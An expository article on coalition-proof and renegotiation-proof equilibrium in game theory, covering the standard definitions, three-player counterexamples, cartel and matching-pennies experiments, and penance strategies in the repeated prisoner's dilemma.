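# Coalition-proof and renegotiation-proof equilibrium, and the difficulty of applying them to one-shot games

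## Threats, agreements and private information: what the definitions build on

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Coalition-proof equilibrium and renegotiation-proof equilibrium are two ways to formalize the idea that an agreement would survive further talk among the people who made it. Economists developed both in the 1980s for agreements that no court or contract enforces, which each party keeps only when it benefits from doing so. Roughly, an agreement is coalition-proof if no group of players could credibly gain by breaking it together, and renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where they would all prefer to replace the rest of it. It is hard to say what either idea requires when people play a game only once and each knows something the others do not.

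Cartels are the standard example. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, designed a small cartel game for the laboratory. Two firms sell over two periods, and in each period they set a Low, Medium or High price without seeing each other's choice. The table shows one firm's profits, and the other firm's are symmetric.

| Own price | Rival charges Low | Rival charges Medium | Rival charges High |
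|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1: Low | 15 | 54 | 54 |
| Period 1: Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 |
| Period 1: High | −24 | −24 | 60 |
| Period 2: Low | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Period 2: Medium | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| Period 2: High | 4 | 4 | 120 |

In Period 1 the firms would like to charge High and earn 60 each, but either could earn 114 by undercutting the other with Medium. Period 2 represents the rest of their relationship. Cooper and Kühn derived its numbers from the profits of an infinitely repeated version of Period 1. In Period 2, neither firm gains by deviating from a shared price if it expects the other to charge that price.

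So the firms agree to charge High in Period 1, then High again in Period 2 if both complied or Low if either cheated. Complying earns a firm 60 + 120 = 180 and cheating earns it 114 + 30 = 144, so the deal holds. A punishment of Medium would be too weak, because cheating would then earn 114 + 90 = 204.

Now suppose that one firm cheats anyway. It has already earned 114, and its rival has already lost 24. The deal calls for a price war that leaves each of them with 30, but they could earn 120 each by calling it off, so both have a reason to renegotiate. If both firms expect this from the start, cheating is worth 114 + 120 = 234 and the deal fails. They charge Low in Period 1 and High in Period 2 and earn 135 each, which is 45 less than they would have earned if they couldn't renegotiate.

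### Strategies, equilibria and repeated games

A *strategy* is a plan for everything that might happen in the game, such as "charge High now, then High again if we both did, and otherwise Low". A *payoff* is a number, such as the cheat's 114, that measures what an outcome is worth to a player. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In Period 1 taken alone, both firms charging Low is a Nash equilibrium, because a firm's payoff falls from 15 to −24 if it alone raises its price.

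One outcome strictly *Pareto-dominates* another if it is better for everyone, and weakly if it is better for someone and worse for no one. In Period 2, High against High strictly dominates Low against Low. The dominance is only weak in an advertising game from Farrell and Maskin (1989), *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Two firms that both advertise at a low level earn nothing; if one of them switches to a high level, it earns 3 and the other still earns nothing. The second firm has no reason to object to the change or to agree to it. For this reason, Ray's (2006) lecture notes, also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, use the strict form, which requires every player to prefer the new deal.

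Players meet in a *one-shot game* once, with no later play in which to reward or punish. In a *repeated game* they play the same one-shot game, now called the *stage game*, over and over. The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Maskin's version two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who "fink" get 0 each, while a player who finks on a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with −1. To compare streams of such payoffs, theorists use a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1, the weight a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. The *average discounted payoff* of a stream g₁, g₂, g₃, … is

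(1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ turns the discounted total into a per-period average. Getting 2 in every period averages to 2, while getting 3 once and 0 ever after averages to 3(1 − δ), which is 0.3 when δ is 0.9. So if both players threaten to fink for ever after any finking, cooperating is at least as good as finking when 2 is at least 3(1 − δ), or equivalently when δ is at least one third.

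A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would never carry out. A firm might deter a rival by threatening to sell below cost for ever, and if the threat works, it is never tested. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories that the players expect never to occur. The cartel's threat meets this requirement, since Low against Low is a Nash equilibrium of Period 2. A *continuation equilibrium* is what an equilibrium of a repeated game prescribes from some history onward. The term can also be used for the two-period cartel, whose deal contains two continuation equilibria for Period 2, High after compliance and Low after cheating. The problem of renegotiation arises because the first strictly Pareto-dominates the second, so both firms would gain by switching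 to High even after cheating.

### The folk theorem

Threats can hold a player down only to the *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above it is 0, because someone who always finks never gets less. By the folk theorem, threats can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the minimax, provided the players are patient enough. Payoffs are feasible if the players could reach them by some mixture of stage-game outcomes, for instance by taking turns.

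An early and simple version, due to James Friedman, uses the threat of a permanent return to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the result for subgame-perfect equilibrium with discounting. It always holds for two players. After any deviation, each player minimaxes the other for a fixed number of periods, and then they return to the original plan; if anyone departs from the punishment, it restarts. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin needed the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. Without that condition the theorem can fail. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, and no equilibrium gives them less than 1/4 on average, although the minimax is 0. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, explains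 that punishers may suffer while punishing and so need an incentive to continue, which is impossible to provide if their payoffs always match the offender's.

In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a player who punishes gets −2 in each period of the punishment, while the offender can secure a payoff of 0. In the two-player proof, such a punisher keeps punishing because stopping would restart the punishment. This deters a player from stopping alone, but it doesn't address two players who agree to stop together, because subgame perfection considers deviations by only one player at a time.

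Threats also require future play with more than one possible equilibrium, and a one-shot game has no future play. If players know that their prisoner's dilemma will end after a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to fink in every round. Threats can work in the two-period cartel because Period 2 has several equilibria, which can serve as reward and punishment.

### What players know privately

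So far, every player has known every other player's payoffs. Real competitors often don't know each other's costs, and Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, used this case to show why theorists had made so little progress on such games. Firm 1's price depends on its guess about firm 2's costs, on its guess about firm 2's guess about firm 1's costs, and so on without end.

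Harsanyi modelled private information as the result of a lottery held before play begins. The lottery assigns each player a *type*, which is whatever that player privately knows, such as that their costs are low. Each player learns only their own type, but all of them know the lottery's odds, which are called the *common prior*. A strategy now assigns an action to each of a player's types, such as "charge Low if my costs are low, otherwise Medium". A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of these strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own.

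Expected when, though? *Ex ante*, before players learn their types, the expectation runs over all types. At the *interim* stage each player knows only their own type and averages over everyone else's. *Ex post*, all types are known. For checking an equilibrium the choice between the first two makes no difference: Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of course notes, contains a short proof that the ex ante and interim conditions pick out the same strategies. (A player who does as well as possible on average must be doing as well as possible for each type that has a positive chance of occurring.)

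Whether players would jointly replace one agreement with another can depend on when they compare the two. Suppose each of two firms is equally likely to have low or high costs. Under agreement A, every firm earns 10. Under agreement B, a firm with low costs earns 16 and one with high costs earns 6. Ex ante, before either firm learns its costs, both prefer B because each expects to earn 11. At the interim stage, when each firm knows only its own costs, a high-cost firm wants to keep A. Ex post, when both firms' costs are known, two low-cost firms would switch to B, two high-cost firms would stay with A, and a mixed pair would disagree. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) distinguished six concepts of efficiency, according to the stage at which welfare is measured and whether players' incentives to misreport what they know are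 taken into account.

### Talk that binds no one

The players might try to settle the matter by talking. *Cheap talk* consists of messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind no one and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give an example in which it conveys private information. An employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and Sally, the applicant, knows whether her ability is high or low. With high ability she gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other; with low ability she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. The employer wants the same match, so Sally has no reason to lie. She tells the truth, and the employer can believe her. If a low-ability Sally also got 2 from the demanding job, she would claim high ability whatever the truth, and her words would carry no information.

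Even in the friendly version there is a second equilibrium. If the employer ignores everything Sally says, she may as well talk nonsense, and if she talks nonsense the employer is right to ignore her. Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium* of this kind (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to predict babbling between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. That seems right, but it is a judgement about how people use language and doesn't follow from the definition of equilibrium. Any theory in which players reach a better agreement by talking has to add an assumption of this sort.

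Players can also talk about what they intend to do. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose a firm in the two-period cartel says "let's both charge High" after the cheating. This message is self-committing, since High is the best reply to High, but it is not self-signalling, because a firm that secretly planned to charge Low would still want its rival to charge High and so earn 56 instead of 30. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that listeners should disregard messages that are self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of his argument but suspect that such messages would help a good deal in practice.

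### Talking into agreements and out of punishments

If such talk works, it works after a breach as well as before one. Economists who apply repeated games mostly look at the good equilibria and use the bad ones as threatened punishments. Farrell and Maskin point out that this practice assumes the players negotiate their way to a good equilibrium at the start. But the same players should be just as able to negotiate again when the time comes to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of defecting forever is supposed to make cooperation possible, but players who believe that cooperation is possible have no reason to give it up just because one of them cheated once. Ray describes the standard theory as needing players to talk at the outset and then stop talking altogether.

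Taken too far, the objection would imply that the past should never affect what players do next, because it is always over. No threat would then work, and repetition could sustain no cooperation. Farrell and Maskin's weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium instead allows play to depend on history, as long as no continuation equilibrium is strictly better for both players than another. Some punishments meet this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, an offender can make amends by cooperating for a while as the injured player defects. The injured player gets 3 a round during this punishment, so has no incentive to end it early.

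Cooper and Kühn chose the two-period cartel because it has no such punishment available, so the theory predicts that a chance to talk between the periods will eliminate collusion. Without communication, prices in Period 1 soon fell to the competitive level. When subjects could chat freely before Period 1, collusion rose, fell and then recovered. The most effective messages were threats harsh enough to make cheating unprofitable, and sending one reduced the sender's cheating by an estimated 40 percent. Contrary to the prediction, collusion was even more common, and never declined, when subjects could chat again between the periods.

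This result is awkward for the theory, though less so than it first appears. Players who could talk after a breach tried to avoid a price war often enough that their financial punishments were the weakest in any treatment with communication. They frequently scolded the cheats instead, and Cooper and Kühn think this explains the result. The premise about renegotiation therefore holds up fairly well, but the prediction failed because the subjects evidently minded the scolding, which the experiment's payoffs did not include. Evidence from an actual cartel is looser but also suggests that financial punishment was limited. In *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) use notes from the weekly meetings of the American sugar refiners' cartel to show that members cheated and that the others retaliated only to a limited extent, partly because of their contracts with selling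 agents.

With two firms, "they agree to forget it" can only mean that both agree. If there is a third firm, the other two might make a private agreement at its expense, so Farrell and Maskin doubted that their own definitions were right for larger groups.

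## 1959–1987: agreements that no group of players would break

In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed *strong equilibrium* to rule out private deals of this kind. A strong equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no group can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together while the other players keep theirs. Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because a group can be a single player. A group can also include all the players, so no other outcome of the game, equilibrium or not, can be better for everyone.

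The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. Mutual finking fails because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together, and mutual cooperation fails because either player would gain by finking alone. But the joint switch to cooperation hardly threatens an agreement to fink, since each player would promise to cooperate and then fink anyway. As Xue (1996) pointed out in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, strong equilibrium implicitly assumes that the members of a deviating group can bind themselves to their new agreement. If players could do that, there would be no reason to consider only Nash equilibria.

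Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, held deviations to the same standard as agreements. A group's deviation rules out an agreement only if no smaller group within that group would credibly break the new plan.

### The definition

Let Γ be a game with player set N, and let s be a list of strategies, one for each player. A *coalition* K is any nonempty set of players. In s, the members of K play s(K) and everyone else plays s(−K). If the outsiders keep to s(−K), the members of K face a game among themselves, the *reduced game* Γ/s(−K). They have the same strategies as in Γ, and if they choose t(K), member i gets uᵢ(t(K), s(−K)), where uᵢ is i's payoff in Γ.

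The definition starts with one player and works upwards:

1. In a game with one player, s is coalition-proof if it gives that player the highest payoff available.
2. In a game with n players, where n is at least 2, suppose that the definition already covers every game with fewer players. Then s is *self-enforcing* if, for every coalition K smaller than N, s(K) is coalition-proof in the reduced game Γ/s(−K).
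3. In the same game, s is a *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium* if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing t has uᵢ(t) > uᵢ(s) for every player i.

Step 3 uses strict Pareto dominance and compares s only with other self-enforcing agreements. If some group would break an agreement, that agreement does not rule out s, even if every player would be better off under it.

Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, proved that the same concept has an equivalent definition that is often easier to use. An agreement is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition within it has a self-enforcing deviation from the new plan that makes all members of the smaller coalition better off.

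With two players, the only coalitions smaller than the whole group are the individual players, so "self-enforcing" means the same as Nash equilibrium. The coalition-proof equilibria are then the Nash equilibria that no other Nash equilibrium strictly Pareto-dominates. Mutual finking is coalition-proof in the prisoner's dilemma because it is the only Nash equilibrium. In Period 2 of the cartel game, High against High is coalition-proof, but the two lower prices are not.

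Coalition-proofness can select fragile agreements. *A theory of coalition-proofness and its applications* (Shinohara 2020) gives an example in which two players each have two strategies, which we can call risky and safe. They get 3 each if both play risky and 2 each if both play safe; if they differ, the risky player gets 1 and the safe player 3. Both playing risky is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to safe still gets 3, and it is coalition-proof because it gives both players more than the other equilibrium, in which both play safe. But safe never does worse than risky and does better if the other player plays safe, so neither player gains by keeping the agreement, and any doubt that the other will keep it is a reason to break it.

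### Three players

With three players, coalition-proofness can select an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another equilibrium. Suppose A chooses U or D, B chooses L or R, and C chooses 1 or 2, at the same time. Each cell gives the payoffs to A, B and C in that order.

| A and B choose | C chooses 1 | C chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| U, L | 0, 0, 10 | −2, −2, 0 |
| U, R | −5, −5, 0 | −5, −5, 0 |
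| D, L | −5, −5, 0 | −5, −5, 0 |
| D, R | 1, 1, −5 | −1, −1, 5 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which no player randomizes, (U, L, 1) and (D, R, 2). All three players prefer the first, with payoffs (0, 0, 10), to the second, with payoffs (−1, −1, 5). There is another equilibrium in which A and B randomize, but it is worse for all three players than either of these.

Whether (U, L, 1) is self-enforcing depends partly on the reduced game between A and B when C's choice is fixed at 1. A and B get 0 each from (U, L), 1 each from (D, R), and −5 each from (U, R) or (D, L). Both (U, L) and (D, R) are Nash equilibria, and (D, R) is strictly better for both players. So (U, L) is not coalition-proof in the reduced game, and (U, L, 1) is not self-enforcing.

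The other equilibrium, (D, R, 2), is self-enforcing because no smaller coalition would deviate from it. With C's choice held at 2, A and B each get −1 from (D, R) and would get −2 from (U, L), so they stay. With B's choice held at R, A gets −5 from U whatever C does, so A keeps to D, and C then prefers 2, which gives 5, to 1, which gives −5. The same reasoning applies to B and C when A's choice is held at D. All three players would prefer (U, L, 1), but that agreement is not self-enforcing, so it does not rule out (D, R, 2). This makes (D, R, 2) the game's only coalition-proof equilibrium, although it is worse for everyone than (U, L, 1). The game has no strong equilibrium, because that concept would rule out (D, R, 2) on the grounds that all three players gain by moving together to (U, L, 1).

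C can foresee that if C chooses 1, A and B can take 1 each and leave C with −5, so C chooses 2. A and B would gladly promise C to play (U, L), since they would then get 0 each instead of −1, but they cannot bind themselves to the promise. All three end up with lower payoffs because A and B can talk privately.

### Deviations that outsiders might answer

Coalition-proofness does not account for how C would respond, because it counts only *nested* deviations, those by smaller groups within the group that has just deviated. It checks whether A or B alone would go on to break their plan to play (D, R), but it holds C's choice at 1. C would gain by switching to 2, and A and B would then get −1 each, less than the 0 they gave up. Xue (1999) raises this objection with a similar game in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*.

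I think the answer depends on what C can find out. <br>

All three choose at the same time, so C can react to the plot only if C hears of it first. Neither A nor B would tell C, because both lose if C switches. Holding C's choice fixed is therefore defensible for a game played once after private conversations.

Xue imagines open negotiation, in which any group may announce what it will do if the others stick to their strategies, any other group may respond, and everyone looks ahead to where the exchange will end. A Nash equilibrium is *negotiation-proof* if no group can raise an objection that eventually leads to another negotiation-proof equilibrium that all its members prefer. *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* does not go as far, but it also tests a deviation against attempts by some of the deviators to recruit outsiders. In the game above, neither A nor B would want to recruit C,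 since 1 is the most that either can get.

Players who look ahead can also upset agreements that seem safe. In another of Xue's games, an agreement pays three players 2 each. Players 1 and 2 could jointly switch to other strategies that still pay them 2 each but cut player 3's payoff to 0. Player 3 would then switch too, to get 1, and players 1 and 2 would end up with 3 and 4. The original agreement is coalition-proof, and even strong, because the joint switch alone gains players 1 and 2 nothing. This objection to the agreement seems right when players can talk openly, because players 1 and 2 can announce the switch and lose nothing by going through with it, whatever player 3 does.

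### Games with no coalition-proof equilibrium

Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium. In Moreno and Wooders's three-player version of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. In two of the Nash equilibria, players 1 and 2 choose the same side and player 3 chooses the opposite one, so players 1 and 2 always lose. They can do better by switching sides together. In the only other Nash equilibrium, everyone tosses a coin, and players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. They can raise this to zero by both choosing heads. Neither player would gain by deviating again after these joint changes, so none of the three equilibria is coalition-proof.

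The obvious plan is for players 1 and 2 to agree secretly on heads or tails at random and both choose it. If player 3 also tosses a coin, everyone gets zero on average and no group can improve on that. Bernheim and colleagues' definition excludes this agreement because it only lets players randomize independently. Moreno and Wooders therefore redefined an agreement as a *correlated strategy*, a probability for each combination of actions. It works as if a mediator drew a combination and privately recommended to each player their own action. The strategy is a *correlated equilibrium* if no individual gains by disobeying, and a *coalition-proof correlated equilibrium* if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that raises all its members' expected payoffs. A deviating coalition can pool its members' recommendations and correlate their actions in any way.

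Correlation can also remove equilibria that the 1987 definition accepts. In Moreno and Wooders's entry game, two firms decide whether to enter a market with room for one. A firm that enters alone gets 1 and its rival gets −1; if both enter they get −2 each, and if neither does they get 0. In one Nash equilibrium each firm enters with probability one half, for an average of −1/2. This is coalition-proof under the 1987 definition because each of the other two equilibria is worse for one of the firms. But the firms could toss a coin to decide who enters. Each would then average 0, and neither would gain by ignoring the result. They could also do this without a coin, by each saying "heads" or "tails" at the same moment and letting firm 1 enter if the words match and firm 2 if they don't.

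When players receive private recommendations, whether an agreement survives can depend on when they can talk. In the game of Chicken, two players get 6 each if both are cautious and 0 each if both are bold, while a bold player facing a cautious one gets 7 and leaves the other with 2. Suppose a mediator never picks "both bold" and picks each of the other three outcomes with probability one third. Each player expects 5. Before hearing their recommendations, both would rather have the mediator pick "both cautious" half the time and each outcome with one bold player a quarter of the time, which is also a correlated equilibrium and gives each an expected 5.25. After hearing them, a player told to be bold expects 7, the highest payoff in the game, and won't agree to any change. Moreno and Wooders let coalitions plan before the recommendations arrive, so the original agreement fails. Ezra Einy and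 Bezalel Peleg considered deviations afterwards, and the agreement survives under their definition. The two definitions disagree, even though everyone's payoffs are common knowledge, because each player's recommendation is private. The same problem arises from the outset when the players in a coalition have private types.

Allowing correlated strategies doesn't guarantee that a coalition-proof equilibrium exists either. Einy and Peleg constructed a three-player game in which the payoffs never add up to more than 5, so the worst-off player in any agreement gets at most 5/3. That player can always join one of the others to secure payoffs of 2 and 3 for the pair, whatever the remaining player does. Moreno and Wooders showed that this deviation is always self-enforcing and benefits both partners, so no correlated equilibrium of the game is coalition-proof.

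Ambrus (2006) argues in *Coalitional Rationalizability* that because some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium, the concept is doubtful even in games that have one. In one example, three players vote secretly on how to divide a dollar, and any division with at least two votes takes effect. Each player also receives $100 if every proposal gives all three at least a quarter, so they should clearly all make such proposals. But there is no coalition-proof equilibrium, essentially because someone always gets more than a quarter and the other two can vote together to take some of it. Ambrus instead lets groups agree to avoid certain strategies without settling exactly what to play. They do so when every member expects more from keeping the restriction than from any strategy it excludes. Some strategies always remain when this step is repeated. In the dollar game, the players should all propose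 at least a quarter for each player, but the method doesn't determine who gets the rest.

The problem is less serious in many of the games that economists study. Moreno and Wooders considered the combinations of strategies that remain after players repeatedly discard any strategy that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. If one remaining combination is at least as good for everyone as all the rest, it is coalition-proof. Shinohara describes a proof, with Federico Quartieri, that all Nash equilibria in definite actions are coalition-proof in a class of games that includes many models of oligopoly and of voluntary contributions to public goods. In these games, a player's best action falls or stays the same as the others' combined action rises, and a higher combined action affects everyone in the same direction. A coalition-proof equilibrium therefore exists whenever there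 is a Nash equilibrium in definite actions, but requiring coalition-proofness excludes none of them.

### An experiment with matching pennies

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, tested the matching game on 69 groups of three, and each group played once. They called the players Blue, Red and White, and had them choose a circle or a square, because "heads" and "tails" might have suggested tossing a coin. If all three figures matched, Blue and Red got $7.50 each; otherwise White got $15. Before choosing, the players typed messages for 15 minutes, to the whole group or privately to one other member. They stayed anonymous, so that nobody could promise a side payment or suffer later for breaking their word.

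| | Blue and Red win | Blue and Red choose the same figure |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 45% | 86% |
| Coalition-proof correlated equilibrium | 50% | 100% |
| Nash equilibrium with independent coin tosses | 25% | 50% |
| Either of the other Nash equilibria | 0% | 100% |

Blue and Red won 31 of the 69 games, which is not significantly different from half. Their choices were strongly correlated with each other, but neither player's choice was significantly correlated with White's. They failed to match ten times, which the theory doesn't allow. In the transcripts, the most common cause was a last-minute proposal to change figures. In three groups a player simply didn't choose the agreed figure. One pair spent the whole 15 minutes discussing strategy and never picked a figure.

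Moreno and Wooders therefore allowed for a chance that a player picks a figure at random by mistake. With an estimated error rate of about 16%, the coalition-proof prediction fits the data well. Even after allowing for errors, they could reject every mixture of the three Nash equilibria. In five further sessions, subjects played three times, with new partners each time. Across all the data, Blue and Red failed to match in 12 of 89 first games but in only 1 of 40 later ones, so inexperience seems to explain most of the mistakes.

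The experiment is good evidence that people who can talk will coordinate in ways that Nash equilibrium leaves out, but weaker evidence for the recursive part of the definition of coalition-proofness. Blue and Red had identical interests, so neither had a reason to betray the other, and the predicted agreement withstands all group deviations, credible or not. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish coalition-proofness from a correlated version of Aumann's stronger concept.

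*When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing* (2000) reports a later experiment relevant to the simpler prediction that talk leads players to the better equilibrium. In two-player coordination games without communication, play converged to an equilibrium that was worse for both players, and communication moved play towards the better one.

### Games with stages

Moreno and Wooders had each group play once, partly because repeated play with the same partners would have let the players renegotiate, and nobody had yet extended the correlated concept to repeated play. The original concept also applies to a one-shot game, in which everyone knows everyone's payoffs and can talk freely beforehand. One can apply it to a longer game by treating each player's complete plan as a single choice, but this doesn't let the players reconsider their agreement once play starts.

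Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston dealt with this by adding a second recursion, on the number of stages. In a game with one player and one stage, a strategy is *perfectly coalition-proof* if it gives the highest payoff. For any larger game, suppose that the definition already covers every game with fewer players or fewer stages, and no more of either. Then s is *perfectly self-enforcing* if it meets two conditions:

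- For every coalition K smaller than N, s(K) is perfectly coalition-proof in the reduced game Γ/s(−K).
- After every history that leaves only part of the game to play, what s prescribes from there on is perfectly coalition-proof in the remaining game.

Finally, s is perfectly coalition-proof if it is perfectly self-enforcing and no other perfectly self-enforcing s′ is strictly better for every player.

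To see what the condition on remaining games does, suppose two players play the following game twice, see the first result before playing again, and each add their own payoffs without discounting.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| B | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game is played once, both players choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing C. Both would do better if they both chose A, but either could then get 5 by switching to B. Over two periods, they can agree to play A first, and then B if both complied or C if either didn't. A player who complies gets 4 + 3 = 7, and one who deviates gets at most 5 + 1 = 6. Like the cartel's deal, the agreement is subgame-perfect.

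It is not perfectly coalition-proof. After a deviation, the remaining game is a single play between two players, and its only coalition-proof equilibrium is for both to choose B. They would therefore drop the punishment and take 3 each instead of 1, so a deviator would get 5 + 3 = 8. Since they will choose B in the second period whatever happens in the first, their first-period choices have to be an equilibrium by themselves. The best they can do is choose B twice, for a total of 6 each.

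Adding more periods makes no difference. Both players always choose B in the last period, so the period before it can't be used to reward or punish earlier play either, and so on back to the start. Cooperation has a better chance if the last period has several equilibria that the players rank differently, since the injured player may then prefer the one that punishes the offender. Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, applied their concepts to cooperation in finite-horizon games, oligopoly and the deterrence of new competitors. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna developed a related theory for finitely repeated games. All of this reasoning starts from the last period, which an infinitely repeated game doesn't have.

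## 1983–1989: Farrell and Maskin's definition for repeated games

Whatever has happened so far in an infinitely repeated game, the players face the same endless series of stage games that they faced at the start. The rewards and punishments in a subgame-perfect agreement are therefore all equilibria of the same game. This suggests testing an agreement by comparing its parts with each other, which does not require a last period to reason back from.

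Joseph Farrell proposed such a test in notes he circulated in 1983 and 1984. B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently had the same idea and at first called it "partial Pareto perfection". The two finished papers appeared in the same journal issue. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, called the property "internal consistency", while Farrell and Maskin called it weak renegotiation-proofness. Farrell and Maskin's name is now the usual one, and Ray uses it in his own lecture notes.

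### The definition

A subgame-perfect equilibrium σ of an infinitely repeated game is *weakly renegotiation-proof* (WRP) if no continuation equilibrium of σ strictly Pareto-dominates another continuation equilibrium of σ. The comparison includes σ itself and the continuation equilibria that follow deviations, even deviations that the players never expect. A pair of payoffs is WRP if some WRP equilibrium has those average discounted payoffs.

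Farrell and Maskin present this as a middle position on how far the past can influence what players do. Subgame perfection allows the past to lead players into a continuation that is worse for both than another, while at the opposite extreme the past would have no influence. Under the WRP definition, players can respond to the past by moving between continuations that they rank differently, but not by moving to one when both prefer another in the same equilibrium. For example, after firm 1 cheats, the firms may move from an even split of the market to one that favours firm 2, but not to a war that is worse for both than the even split.

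Every repeated game whose stage game has a Nash equilibrium also has a WRP equilibrium. The players can play that Nash equilibrium in every period, whatever has happened before. Nobody gains by deviating, because each action is a best reply and the future does not depend on it. Every continuation is the same, so none is better for the players than another.

An equilibrium can be WRP even when both players would prefer a different equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, finking in every period is WRP. Cooperating under the threat of finking for ever after any breach, often called *grim punishment*, is better for both players but is not WRP, because the cooperative continuation gives each player 2 while the punishment gives each 0. The definition compares only continuations of the same equilibrium, and an equilibrium in which players always fink has no cooperative continuation. Farrell and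 Maskin therefore treat WRP as necessary but not sufficient for surviving renegotiation, and they define a stronger concept that also compares an equilibrium with other WRP equilibria. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, report that economists largely agree that the condition is necessary but still disagree about how to strengthen it.

### Penance in the prisoner's dilemma

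Farrell at first thought that his test would eliminate cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and leave only finking in every period. The guess was natural because the obvious punishment, mutual finking, hurts both players. But Eric van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimax, using punishments that the punisher always gains from carrying out. A reviewer of the version published in 1989 called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

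With the payoffs used so far (2 each for cooperating, 0 each for finking, and 3 against −1 when only one player finks), one period of penance is enough to support cooperation. The players cooperate until one of them finks. In the next period the cheat cooperates while the injured player finks, and then both cooperate again. If the cheat refuses, the penance starts again in the following period.

| | Period of the cheating | Period of penance | Every later period |
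|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat's payoff | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Injured player's payoff | −1 | 3 | 2 |

A player who cheats gains 1 immediately and loses 3 one period later, compared with cooperating throughout. The loss is worth 3δ at the time of cheating, so the player has no net gain from cheating if δ is at least 1/3.

The cheat must also be willing to do the penance. Someone who accepts it gets −1 now and 2 in every later period, for an average of

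(1 − δ)(−1) + 2δ = 3δ − 1.

A player who refuses the penance and finks gets 0 now and faces the same penance next period, for an average payoff of δ(3δ − 1). Accepting is at least as good when 3δ − 1 ≥ 0, which again requires δ ≥ 1/3. The injured player has no reason to deviate, since 3 is the highest payoff in the game and they then get 2 in every later period, as they did before.

When the penance begins, the cheat can expect an average payoff of 3δ − 1 and the injured player 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ. For any δ below 1, the cheat gets less than the cooperation payoff of 2 and the injured player gets more. The cheat would therefore like to go straight back to cooperation, but the injured player would not, so the equilibrium is WRP.

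Grim punishment has the same threshold, as shown earlier, and no threat could lower it, because a cheat can always secure at least 0 per period by finking for ever. At δ = 1/3, one period of penance lowers the cheat's average payoff to 0, the same as endless finking would. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a short reply to van Damme, acknowledged the mistake in the early notes and confirmed that renegotiation leaves the range of discount factors unchanged in this game. They had also found a general result showing that the prisoner's dilemma is unusual in this respect.

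### Which payoffs survive

The result, Theorem 1 in Farrell and Maskin's main paper, is a condition on the stage game alone. Let a be a pair of actions, one for each player, and let gᵢ(a) be player i's payoff from it. Player i's *cheating payoff* cᵢ(a) is the most i could get while the other player, j, sticks to their part of a. Let V* be the set of feasible payoff pairs that give both players more than their minimax payoffs. Actions can be random. The theorem assumes that each player can afterwards see the probabilities the other used, although Farrell and Maskin say this is not strictly necessary.

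Take a pair of payoffs v = (v₁, v₂) in V*. Suppose that there is an action pair a¹ for punishing player 1 and an action pair a² for punishing player 2 (the superscripts are labels, not powers), with

- c₁(a¹) < v₁ and g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂;
- c₂(a²) < v₂ and g₁(a²) ≥ v₁.

By the theorem, v is then WRP for every δ close enough to 1. Conversely, if v is WRP for some δ, there are action pairs that meet these conditions with cᵢ(aⁱ) ≤ vᵢ in place of the strict inequality.

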